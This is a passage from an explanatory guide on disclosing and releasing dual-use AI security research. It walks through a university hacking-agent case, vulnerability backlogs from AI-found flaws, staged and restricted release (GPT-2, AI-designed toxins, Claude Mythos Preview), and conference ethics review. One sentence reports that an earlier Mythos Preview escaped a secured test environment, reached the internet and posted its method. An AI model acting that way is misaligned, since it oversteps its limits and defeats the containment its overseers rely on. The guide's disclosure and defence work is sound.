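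Warning defenders before publication works only if it gives them a head start on attackers. O'Brien and colleagues state that this requires attackers either not to know that the capability exists or to have no access to a model that has it. The university team's main finding meets neither condition, since Fang and colleagues published a similar one in 2024 and anybody can rent a suitable model. A new technique in the team's method might still meet the first condition. For the rest of the work, the coordinator would be useful mainly for passing on the warning, because a government office, unlike a university department, can reach thousands of hospitals.

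Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. They worry that a government office will leak their trade secrets, that a regulator will punish them for what they report, and that the news will damage their reputation. Some tests also carry legal risks, because a person who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may be committing a crime. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ask for legal protection along with the duty to report. Their experts also widely agreed that current definitions of a dangerous capability are too vague. Companies could therefore flood the office with trivial reports for fear of missing something, or avoid publicity by deciding that nothing they had found was serious enough to report.

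### What exists of the proposal

In 2024 the closest thing to mandatory reporting was a rule under Executive Order 14110 that required companies to send some test results to the Commerce Department. O'Brien and colleagues already doubted that its legal basis could support a permanent system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Parts of the design exist as voluntary arrangements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gives testers at the American and British government AI institutes its safeguard designs, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from the filters that screen conversations. The testers look for bypasses and report them privately, sometimes through daily contact. This is coordinated disclosure with a named recipient and people who know the system well, and it is probably the best model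 for handling bypasses. But it depends on an agreement between the institutes and one company, which decides what to share.

Developers have been slower to warn each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process in which developers tell each other about significant risks they discover and how to remedy them. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that companies held back because they feared losing intellectual property and were unsure whether competition law allowed such sharing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, was then starting to coordinate sharing among its members. O'Brien and colleagues could not tell how far this would extend to test results, and companies outside the Forum might not share through it at all.

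Confidentiality terms can delay a warning even when the person who has it wants to share it. Quartz (2026) reports that, after pressure from lawmakers, the rules of Anthropic's Project Glasswing were changed to let partners warn others. The university team should make sure that no agreement it signs would delay a warning. It could also send its report to a government AI institute, which may already have contacts at several developers.

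### When models find the flaws

The routine is under strain even for ordinary flaws, which it suits best, because models now find them faster than people can check and fix them. When Anthropic used Claude to look for flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, three of its researchers confirmed the first one before filing a report with a suggested patch. By then Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without confirming each item.

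Mozilla has paid security staff and can sort through that many reports, but many open-source projects can't. Anthropic's figures for its whole programme, which cover the year to 2 November 2026, show where the backlog forms.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
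| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. That figure makes progress look somewhat worse than it is, because many reports are recent and patches take time. However, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check, so some may be mistaken. Anthropic says human checking limits the number of reports. The firms had confirmed more than 4,000 findings that had not gone to maintainers by the checked route, though some duplicated known flaws. In *About this dashboard*, Anthropic also explains that three of its totals fell between October and November, mainly because it had counted some flaws more than once.

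In mid-2026 Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 1,596 reports out of 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that reporting them all at that pace would take about 2.4 years. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws and so has an interest in the subject, but his arithmetic is easy to check. Anthropic has since reported thousands more flaws, raising the share reported from 7% to 13%, but the number of unreported candidates has grown from about 21,000 to about 33,000.

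Garrity also found ten flaws that Anthropic had not disclosed by their 90-day deadline. He thought the company's policy was contradictory because Anthropic promised both to release details as soon as a patch appeared and to wait 45 days after the patch. The two promises are compatible if the earlier notice is less detailed, but Anthropic did not explain in the policy how the notices would differ.

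The current version, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still doesn't explain the wait, which is now 30 days. The larger change is to the deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, down from 90. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic will try an outside coordinator, and it will publish when the deadline expires. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days.

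One good reason for shorter deadlines is that if one company's model can find a flaw, another's probably can too. Garrity cites a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. Criminals may find the same flaws and tell nobody. But of the 57 reports that vendors closed on Project Zero's list, 38 took longer than 30 days, even though those vendors are mostly large companies. They had a 90-day deadline and might have moved faster under a shorter one, but volunteers with day jobs have less room to speed up.

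Anthropic tries to compensate by including a possible patch where it can and by agreeing on a pace with any project before sending it a large number of reports. The agreed pace may matter more to a small project than the deadline. A project that may be able to handle three reports a month with 30 days for each won't be able to handle 60 at once, even with 90 days.

OpenAI, by contrast, sets no fixed publication date. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks each flaw that an automated system finds, and the company reports it privately. It usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't made a proper effort, or if the public interest requires it. According to *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI leaves the date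 open because its models will find more bugs, and more complex ones, that take longer to fix properly. This is easier on maintainers, but it leaves users waiting for as long as OpenAI thinks the vendor is trying, and under the policy's own terms nobody may rely on it.

Some flaws are so common that setting a deadline doesn't help. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* from OpenSSF, a foundation that supports open-source security, notes that certain types appear in more projects than anyone could reasonably contact by hand. It looks to automated tools that would report the flaws and distribute fixes. Maintainers would still have to review each fix, but they wouldn't have to write it.

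### A timetable for the worked case

The university team can borrow the useful parts of all this. Day 0 below is the day on which its warnings go out.

| Day | What the team does |
|---|---|
| −14 | Asks a colleague to repeat the main test, and finds a named person at each organisation it plans to warn |
| 0 | Sends each of them a private report with the main result, an outline of the method and the planned dates, but no code |
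| 15 | Goes to a CERT or a government AI institute wherever nobody has answered |
| 30 | Publishes the headline result, with advice on patching |
| 60 | Runs the agent again to test whatever the model developer has changed |
| 75 | Decides on any request for more time, and grants 14 days at most, once |
| 90 | Publishes the method description in the form that its signatories approved |
| 180 | Reviews what it has withheld |

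The team should send its reports to the developer of the model it used, other developers whose models work about as well in the agent, the national cybersecurity agency, and whoever advises hospitals on computer security. The vendors of the old software need only a courtesy note. If the agent has found a new flaw, the team should report it separately and leave it out of the paper until that report's own 90 days have passed.

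Day 0 should come before the team submits the paper to a conference. Lent and colleagues describe a reviewer who learns from an anonymous manuscript that his employer's product has a serious flaw. He must either break the confidentiality of peer review or leave the customers exposed. He would not have faced that choice if the researchers had warned the company first.

The team publishes the headline result early because attackers learn almost nothing new from it and fewer people patch during each week of delay. The month's notice gives the cybersecurity agency time to prepare instructions, which make a warning much more useful. The code has no release date because no amount of notice will get every old server patched. If criminals start using the team's new trick in the meantime, the team should shorten the remaining wait to about a week and publish what defenders need to recognise it.

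Waiting 90 days is easier if the team doesn't risk losing credit for its work. Anthropic publishes a *hash* of each finding, a short code computed from the full text, before it reveals the details. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but anyone who later sees the text can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The team could publish a hash of its draft on day 0 and later prove what it knew then, even if a rival published first.

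The timetable can fail even if nobody refuses to cooperate. For instance, an automatic reply from a general address may mean that nobody has read the report. By day 15, the team should be able to name someone at each organisation who has confirmed that they understand the finding and can act on it. Otherwise, the team should not count that organisation as warned, even if it has a record of sending the report.

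Repeated requests for more time are harder to judge, because a company that is retraining a model may need months. The team should ask what the company has done since its last request and what it will have finished by the new date. If the company has a good answer, it can have 14 more days. If it asks again after that, it most likely has no fix or has given the work a low priority. The team should then publish with whatever advice it can offer, leaving out details that would help only attackers.

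The developer may also announce a fix that nobody outside the company has tested. The team should run the agent again with the original instructions, then with the same request in different words, and then with another company's model. If the fix stops only the original wording, the capability remains. Even if the fix works on the developer's own model, the hospital is no safer if the agent works just as well on a competitor's. The team should report all three results in the paper, and if the developer closes the team's account before the tests can be run, the paper should report that too.

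## Choosing how much to release, and to whom

The timetable gives the university team 90 days to decide what form its method description will take and sets no release date for the code. The team could publish all, part, or none of either.

### The options for release

The table below lists the choices from most open to most closed. In a *staged release*, the team publishes in steps and decides before each one whether to continue. Under *restricted access*, the team gives an artefact only to vetted people or organisations, who must accept conditions.

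| Option | What defenders and other researchers lose | What attackers can rebuild | Whether the team can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Time to prepare | They don't need to rebuild anything | No |
| Omitted details | An easy way to check the result or test their own systems | Most of it, if they are skilled | It can add details later but can't take any back |
| Staged release | Early use of the stronger versions | The stages already out, and perhaps the next one | It can stop before the next step |
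| Restricted access | Everything beyond the public paper, if they are refused or never apply | Little from the paper, everything if a recipient leaks | It can stop admitting people but can't recall copies |
| Withholding | The warning as well as the tool | Only what they can find for themselves | Yes, until someone leaks or rediscovers it |

The team can pick a different row for each output. It can release the headline result in full, so the harder choices concern the method description and the code.

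When the team is unsure, the last column should count for a lot, because the team can publish withheld code later but can't take back code it has already published. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes this argument about *open-weight* models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. People can copy the weights indefinitely and retrain the model to drop its safeguards, so the developer cannot undo the release.

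This favours caution, but withholding can also cause harm that nobody can undo. If a paper is withheld until May, criminals might break into a hospital server in April that the hospital would have patched in March had the paper been available.

Leaving out details is the compromise that takes the least work, since the team can do it alone in an afternoon. But it is easy to get wrong, because the detail that would help a criminal is often the one another researcher needs, as with the prompt that Fang and colleagues withheld.

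In a staged release, the developer needs to make good use of the time between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes these gaps as time for monitoring misuse and studying possible harms, which can take weeks, months or sometimes years. The developer also has to keep whatever it has not yet released secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, running the model on its own machines and letting people send requests, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

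### Published attacks as training data

Omitting details helps only while readers can't easily fill them in. Patrick Fussell, who leads a team that carries out simulated attacks on companies, argues in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that filling them in is getting easier. AI developers train models on text from the web, including blog posts, code and conference talks about new attacks. Six years ago, a novice who read about a technique still had to set up a laboratory, debug failed attempts and practise, which gave defenders time to respond. A model that has learned the technique can now do much of this work for the novice.

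Fussell offers no measurements, and a single paper adds little to the decades of hacking research already online. Training a new model on the paper takes time, although a model with web search can read it the day it appears. Defenders can use the same models.

His argument still matters for the university team's D-Score. If a coding model can now do the expert's part in rebuilding the agent, the method description's reproducibility rating should rise from 1 to 2. The extra point would move the description into the coordinated tier, where the team may publish only the general pattern.

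Fussell expects the most advanced attack research to move into private groups over the coming years. He already sees speakers describing techniques without releasing all their code, and developers sharing new tools only with people they know. He admits that newcomers would find the field harder to enter, and that security companies that build their detection from public research would need private partnerships. In return, he expects techniques to stay effective for longer. That would help IBM, which sells simulated attacks, but it would also help any criminals who have the same techniques.

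### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2 and announced that the company would not release the full model, out of concern about malicious use. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI changed its position and began releasing larger versions in stages.

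| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, and a basic detector of such text |
| August | 774 million | A report, and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, and an updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger models after long negotiations. One studied whether extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda, one whether readers believed its text, one its biases, and one how well software could detect its output. OpenAI staff also monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse before.

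The people monitoring the forums found discussion of misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing code to carry it out. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning had drawn the model to the attention of some of the people it was worried about. Discussion had declined by mid-May. The monitoring couldn't rule out misuse by skilled criminals or governments, who don't usually plan on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

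In November, OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, other developers had released larger models, and publishing the weights would help researchers build detectors. Readers also found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's. The Cornell researchers measured average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model.

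The argument from credibility has a weakness, because splitting a release into stages can make every stage look minor. The last step added only 0.19 points, but the last two together added 0.84. A field can likewise publish something dangerous through a series of papers that each add a little. The team should compare each stage with what was public before the first one.

OpenAI also said it was continuing so that others would have an example of a complete staged release. This is an odd reason to take the final step, because stopping at the third stage would also have taught people something.

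There was still no adequate defence after nine months. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose GPT-2 writes 1% of the posts on a forum and the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and GPT-2 posts. Humans would then have written about 84% of the posts it flags.

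The main criticism of withholding GPT-2 at the time was that the model was too easy to copy. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Connor Leahy planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University released theirs, which was the same size as the model OpenAI was still withholding. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no previous experience with language models and adapted code from a similar system. Google provided about $50,000 worth of computing. The students argued that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

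This is roughly what the unilateralist's curse predicts. Several groups held the model, most kept it private, and the most optimistic one published it. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the engineer Chip Huyen thought staged release had achieved little for a model that was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent. Companies mostly added safeguards to their models before release instead of holding the models back.

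The university team would find staging harder than OpenAI did. Someone who downloads a deliberately weak version of the agent can connect it to a stronger model in minutes, whereas turning a small language model into the large one requires expensive retraining. A weak first stage might therefore give away most of the final one.

### AI-designed toxins

A biosecurity case shows how restricted access can work. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders against known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft used AI protein-design tools to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the toxin ricin. They worked only on a computer, so they did not establish that the altered proteins would be toxic. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that up to 100% of the ricin-like designs evaded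 two major companies' screening in tests.

Unlike the university team, Horvitz and Wittmann had obvious people to warn. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they began with the leaders of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. They also contacted an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and biosecurity experts in federal agencies, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). As the group grew, Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software, asked whom it was safe to tell. The group decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be included. Telling such people gives away very little, and they may be able to help.

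The group worked confidentially for ten months on a better screening method. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that DNA companies around the world received the resulting patch. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the project began, which is far longer than the 90 days a software vendor usually gets. The delay was easier to justify because a fairly small number of companies could close most of the gap and were working on it.

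*Science* had rejected an earlier version of the paper. The Tech (2025) reports that this version described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. That did not surprise Horvitz, who wanted to keep malicious people from reproducing it. The researchers had also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to publish.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a process for sharing sensitive data and code through an outside organisation. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material and sorts it into tiers by how much harm it could do. Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including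 a promise not to pass it on. The process also allows for material to be declassified once the risk falls, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely.

Most research groups would forget the last two provisions. Fang and colleagues' offer to share their prompt lasts only as long as someone answers the email, and Conjecture's policy did not cover the company's closure. IBBIS has both money and a successor arrangement, so a researcher should still be able to apply in 20 years.

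The arrangement isn't entirely independent of the authors, since Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS worked on the project. A reviewer with no connection to the paper could better judge a request from someone who wants to show that the paper is wrong. A process that asks where applicants work could also disadvantage people outside well-known institutions. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interviewed more than 20 experts on access to biological AI tools. It recommended access tiers based on risk but also wanted security balanced against fair access. Publishing the number of requests and refusals, with reasons, would help outsiders check that balance.

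The fix seems to have worked fairly well against existing tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four patched programs could still recognise the altered proteins when an order contained only short fragments of them. Two did so reliably with fragments as short as 50 DNA bases, without further changes. The third missed too many fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

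The test was somewhat favourable to the software. Apart from the original toxins, it used only designs that at least three of the four programs had already caught when the order was not split. It therefore measured the effect of splitting an order and gives little information about designs the patch misses altogether. The authors also include people from a company that makes screening software and from two that sell DNA. They openly acknowledge the main limit, which is that the programs look for similarity to known threats and would fail if AI tools learned to design working toxins unlike any of them. The supporting data are again available only through IBBIS.

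The university team could copy most of the access process, though probably not the endowment. The patch would be harder to copy, because DNA companies could update their screening without any action from customers, whereas a patch for hospital software protects a hospital only once that hospital installs it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It was much better than earlier models at exploiting them. In a test with flaws in Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

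Anthropic therefore limited the model to defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder lists eleven partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access to check and secure critical software.

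Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A search using 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $375, which is negligible for a bank but significant for a volunteer project that runs such a search every day.

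The plan also had stages, based on safeguards rather than size. Anthropic intended to test and improve new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before making Mythos-class models widely available. Security professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards blocked would be able to apply for an exemption. Anthropic had a better reason to wait between stages than OpenAI did in 2019, because it knew what it wanted to finish before the next one.

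Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger too, though most of it came from its own tests. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. This kind of access suits such flaws because many of the partners write or maintain the affected software and can repair it before criminals have a comparable model.

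A hosted model is easier to control than code. The developer can monitor how a customer uses it and close the account, while a recipient of the university team's code can run it unobserved. But closing an account doesn't retrieve exploits the customer has already produced. The model itself can also bypass the restriction. During internal use, an earlier version of Mythos Preview escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites.

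The risk also grows with every organisation admitted, as it did with the people who shared Conjecture's secrets. If each of 50 organisations has a 99% chance of preventing misuse, the chance that all of them prevent it is only about 61%. With ten organisations it is about 90%, but far fewer defenders get the tool.

### How much time restriction buys

Restricting a release delays attackers only until they build an equivalent tool themselves, someone else publishes one, or a recipient leaks the original, whichever happens first. A model that would take a rival two years to build can still reach attackers within two weeks.

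There is little evidence so far. Six to nine months passed between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 and the Brown students' release, while the delay for Stable Diffusion was 12 days. For the most advanced models, the best guide is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put this gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to shrink, and in July 2026 *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) put it at only a few months.

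For a model like Mythos Preview, a delay of several months therefore seems a reasonable guess, and more than a year would be surprising. Neither estimate measures what attackers can do with these models in practice. An open model that matches a closed one on a test may do worse inside a messy hospital network. But attackers can retrain an open model specifically for hacking, which would shorten the delay. Defenders may also lose some of that time to signing agreements and learning to use what they have been given.

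The university team can expect a shorter delay from withholding its code, since others can replace the code without training a new model. If the team publishes a full method description, a competent programmer might rebuild the agent in days. Someone without those skills would have to wait until a programmer posts a copy.

A restriction on release can stop being useful within months, even when each of the other groups able to build an equivalent agent is unlikely to publish one in any given month. Suppose, with invented rates, that there are five such groups and each has a 5% chance of publishing per month. The chance that none has done so after *t* months is 0.95⁵ᵗ, which is 46% after three months and 21% after six. The average wait is a little over four months.

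The value of that time depends on what defenders do with it. For example, if 1,000 hospital servers have a known flaw and their owners patch 10% of the remaining servers each month, 729 are still exposed after three months. If security advisers use the agent to find exposed servers and telephone the owners, and this doubles the monthly rate to 20%, only 512 are exposed after three months. After six months, 262 are exposed, compared with 531 without the calls.

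In this example, the three-month delay alone let owners patch 271 servers before attackers got the code, and using the code for defence protected another 217. A team that restricts access but recruits no defenders therefore loses almost half the possible benefit. In practice, some servers would always be exposed, because researchers keep finding new flaws in software already in use.

For that reason, a hospital should spend some of the time on measures that don't depend on any particular flaw. Saxe lists common weaknesses. Administrators' login pages are often open to the internet, and many accounts need only a password. Some accounts can do far more than their owners need. Many networks are "flat", so someone who breaks into a reception computer can reach every other machine. Logging, which would reveal the break-in, often doesn't work.

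A hospital can take a login page off the internet in a day and add a second login check within weeks. Dividing up its network may take most of a year. If an old server runs a medical device and can't be patched, the hospital can at least isolate that server from systems that don't need to reach it. The hospital doesn't need the team's code for any of this, but a demonstration that the agent can get from the reception computer to the pharmacy system may persuade the people who control the budget to fund the work.

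### Saxe's objection to restriction

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks restrictions of this kind make people less safe. In his view, new hacking capabilities help whichever side adopts them faster, and defenders have the better chance. They outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organisation they like, so AI adds less to what they can do.

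He also thinks attackers will mostly avoid closed models, where company staff can spot and block them, and will use open-weight models instead. Keeping a closed model from the public would then hold back defenders more than criminals. He would make advanced hacking capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse.

Saxe goes further and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models as well. He admits that this would help attackers in ways nobody could monitor. But he thinks it would be worse for democracies to rely on Chinese models that run commands on their servers and that the Chinese government might control. This argument is about national dependence and has little bearing on whether a university should post an attack agent.

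As evidence, he notes that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years without transforming crime, and that company and government reports up to mid-2026 found that AI mostly improved existing methods. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about agents that carry out whole attacks, because they were newer, and his article appeared on 1 July, too early to consider the attack on Thailand's finance ministry.

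His claim about skilled attackers is probably right but doesn't cover the people who worry the university team most. A petty criminal who can't break into a hospital today could gain a great deal, and hospitals with old servers may have been safe from such people only because an attack took some skill.

Defenders could instead get the tool first, as Project Glasswing tried to arrange. A few months' head start should be valuable if adoption speed decides who benefits. But early access on Glasswing's scale gives up the advantage of numbers that Saxe describes, because some 50 organisations are a tiny fraction of the world's defenders. The head start also goes to companies that already have good security staff. Smaller organisations eventually get these companies' patches, but someone has to install them.

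For closed models, Saxe and Anthropic disagree mainly about how many people to admit and how soon, since Saxe also wants monitoring and Anthropic also planned a wide release. Saxe's argument relies on monitoring, so it is much weaker for the team's code, because the team can't monitor how people use it once they have downloaded it.

### Access to the university team's code

The team could keep some of the benefits of monitoring by running the agent itself, so that nobody outside the team has the code. A hospital would apply, prove that it owns the network and agree in writing to the test, and the team would send back a list of what needs fixing. But testing live hospital systems is risky and needs trained staff, and a university may not want to provide free security testing.

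It would be more realistic to give the code to a few organisations that already do such work, perhaps the national cybersecurity agency, the people who advise hospitals on security and two or three penetration-testing firms. They should promise to test only networks whose owners have agreed, to keep records of each use and not to pass the code on. One outside research group should also get the code, for use on isolated machines, to check the main result.

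After three months, the team should ask these recipients how many networks they have tested and how many flaws the owners have fixed. If the answer is none, the restricted release has helped no one, and the team should find more active recipients. If someone else has posted an equally effective agent by then, withholding the code no longer slows attackers much, and the team should ask its signatories to reconsider a public release. That would also reach defenders who may never have heard of the application process, such as a small company's network administrator.

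## Passing ethics review at security conferences

If the university team submits its paper to a conference, people it didn't choose will also judge whether publication is ethical. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where reviewers read full papers, and acceptance at a leading conference can establish a doctoral student's career. The organisers publish their rules each year in a *call for papers*.

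Happe and Cito compared the ethics rules of six security conferences for 2026. In the table, "sometimes" means a rule covers only certain papers, or the organisers encourage but don't require authors to follow it.

| What authors must provide | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A section headed as ethics | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
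| An analysis of stakeholders | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| A weighing of benefits and harms | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Mitigations | Yes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| A discussion of misuse | Sometimes | No | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| An account of any ethics board review | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

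All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance, so a team could fail review there without knowing what the organisers expected. None of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse, the main issue for a hacking agent.

USENIX Security has the most extensive ethics requirements, and CCS refers authors to them for details. Every USENIX Security submission needs an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors must also attest that they believe their research was ethical and that what they plan to do after publication is ethical too. For the university team, those plans include what it will do with the code.

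A second compulsory appendix covers open science. Authors must make their code and data available when they submit, or explain why they can't. USENIX accepts the explanation that attackers could use a method before defences are in place. The team can argue this, although its case is unusual because patches exist but owners haven't installed them. USENIX withdraws its acceptance of a paper if the authors withhold artefacts without a satisfactory reason, and it expects authors to share whatever they safely can. The team might release descriptions of its test networks and edited records of the agent's runs.

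If authors supply an artefact at submission, USENIX makes acceptance conditional on that artefact staying publicly available. A team that uploads its code so reviewers can check the result may therefore have committed itself to publishing that code. The university team should ask the chairs about confidential access before it uploads anything.

### A stakeholder-based ethics analysis

USENIX expects authors to list everyone affected, describe the harms and benefits, explain the mitigations and justify the decision to go ahead. Authors may use another approach if they justify it. For the first step, *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) matches research methods, such as looking for flaws or interviewing users, to the groups they are most likely to affect, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*.

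The list of stakeholders should include organisations, society at large and the research team itself. USENIX wants the most junior members of a team to be free to make decisions that are right for them, so a doctoral student should be able to decline to work on an attack tool. For each stakeholder, the authors consider the effects of the research separately from the effects of its publication.

| Stakeholder | Effect of doing the research | Effect of publishing it |
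|---|---|---|
| Owners of old servers | None, if the agent stays in the test network | A reason to patch, or a break-in |
| Hospital patients | None, on the same condition | Safer records, or delayed treatment after an attack |
| Security advisers | None | A cheaper way to find exposed servers |
| Model developer | Fees, and perhaps a breach of its terms of use | A chance to improve monitoring, and bad publicity |
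| Doctoral students | Training, and legal trouble if the agent escapes | Credit, and possibly blame after an attack |

The middle column lists almost no harms, so a team that considered only its experiments would find little to worry about. This is why USENIX also asks about publication.

Harms include violations of rights as well as tangible losses. A researcher who reads someone's private data without permission wrongs that person even if they suffer no tangible loss. The authors then explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.

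In the last step, authors must justify both doing the research and publishing it. They can weigh harms against benefits, ask whether they are violating anyone's rights, or do both. These approaches can lead to different decisions. For example, publishing the team's method could prevent more break-ins than it causes and still put patients at risk without their consent. USENIX wants authors to explain how they decided in such cases, and warns them against making a decision first and then finding an argument for it. It also says that the right choice is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it.

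The university team could fill its appendix with something like this:

> This research involved no human subjects, and we ran all experiments in an isolated environment. Our agent could in principle be misused, but we believe the benefits to defenders outweigh the risks, and that openness will help the community develop better defences. We followed the principles of the Menlo Report.

A useful version would be more specific:

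> The people most at risk from this paper are those who depend on unpatched servers, including hospital patients, and they have not agreed to that risk. Security advisers gain a cheaper way to find such servers. We went ahead with the experiments because the agent could reach only our own machines and the model provider's service. On 29 January we sent the main result to three model developers, a national cybersecurity agency and an adviser to hospitals, and one developer has replied. We will test any changes the developers make and report the outcome in the final version. We withhold the code because it would let unskilled people attack many targets. A skilled reader could still rebuild the agent, and we have no way to prevent that. Better models will probably make the agent more dangerous. One of our five signatories wanted us to remove the planning technique, but we kept it because the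 hospital adviser needs it to recognise an attack. We are publishing because owners who learn that attacks have become cheaper can still patch their servers.

The first version would fit almost any paper about a hacking agent. The second contains claims that a reviewer can question, such as whether the adviser really needs the planning technique. In it, the team also admits to a harm that it can't prevent. The sentence about better models follows Happe and Cito's recommendation that authors consider how future models would change their analysis. Happe and Cito also want authors to report any safeguard bypass to the model's developer.

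A team that writes the appendix still needs to disclose flaws. If the agent finds a new one, USENIX expects the team to tell the vendor right away, unless it has convincing reasons to wait. The team shouldn't delay that report to send it with its other warnings. Approval from a university ethics board isn't enough on its own, because USENIX doesn't expect such boards to know much about security research.

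### How a research ethics committee handles a paper

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, CCS 2026) examines how the four leading security conferences, USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, CCS and NDSS, came to review ethics. It draws on 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms, and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call in 2013, in one sentence. The other three had followed by 2017.

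Security conferences introduced research ethics committees in 2022, partly because of a scandal. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted flawed code changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without telling its developers or asking for their consent. IEEE S&P accepted the resulting paper for its 2021 conference, and the developers objected. USENIX Security's first committee had 15 experienced reviewers from different fields.

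A paper usually reaches the ethics committee because an ordinary reviewer flags it. One or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission website. They might ask the university team which developers it warned, or whether the agent could have reached the internet. The committee makes a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. In the team charter's terms, the committee has a right to be consulted and the chairs have a veto. CCS has no central ethics committee, so the chairs of its subject tracks handle these reviews.

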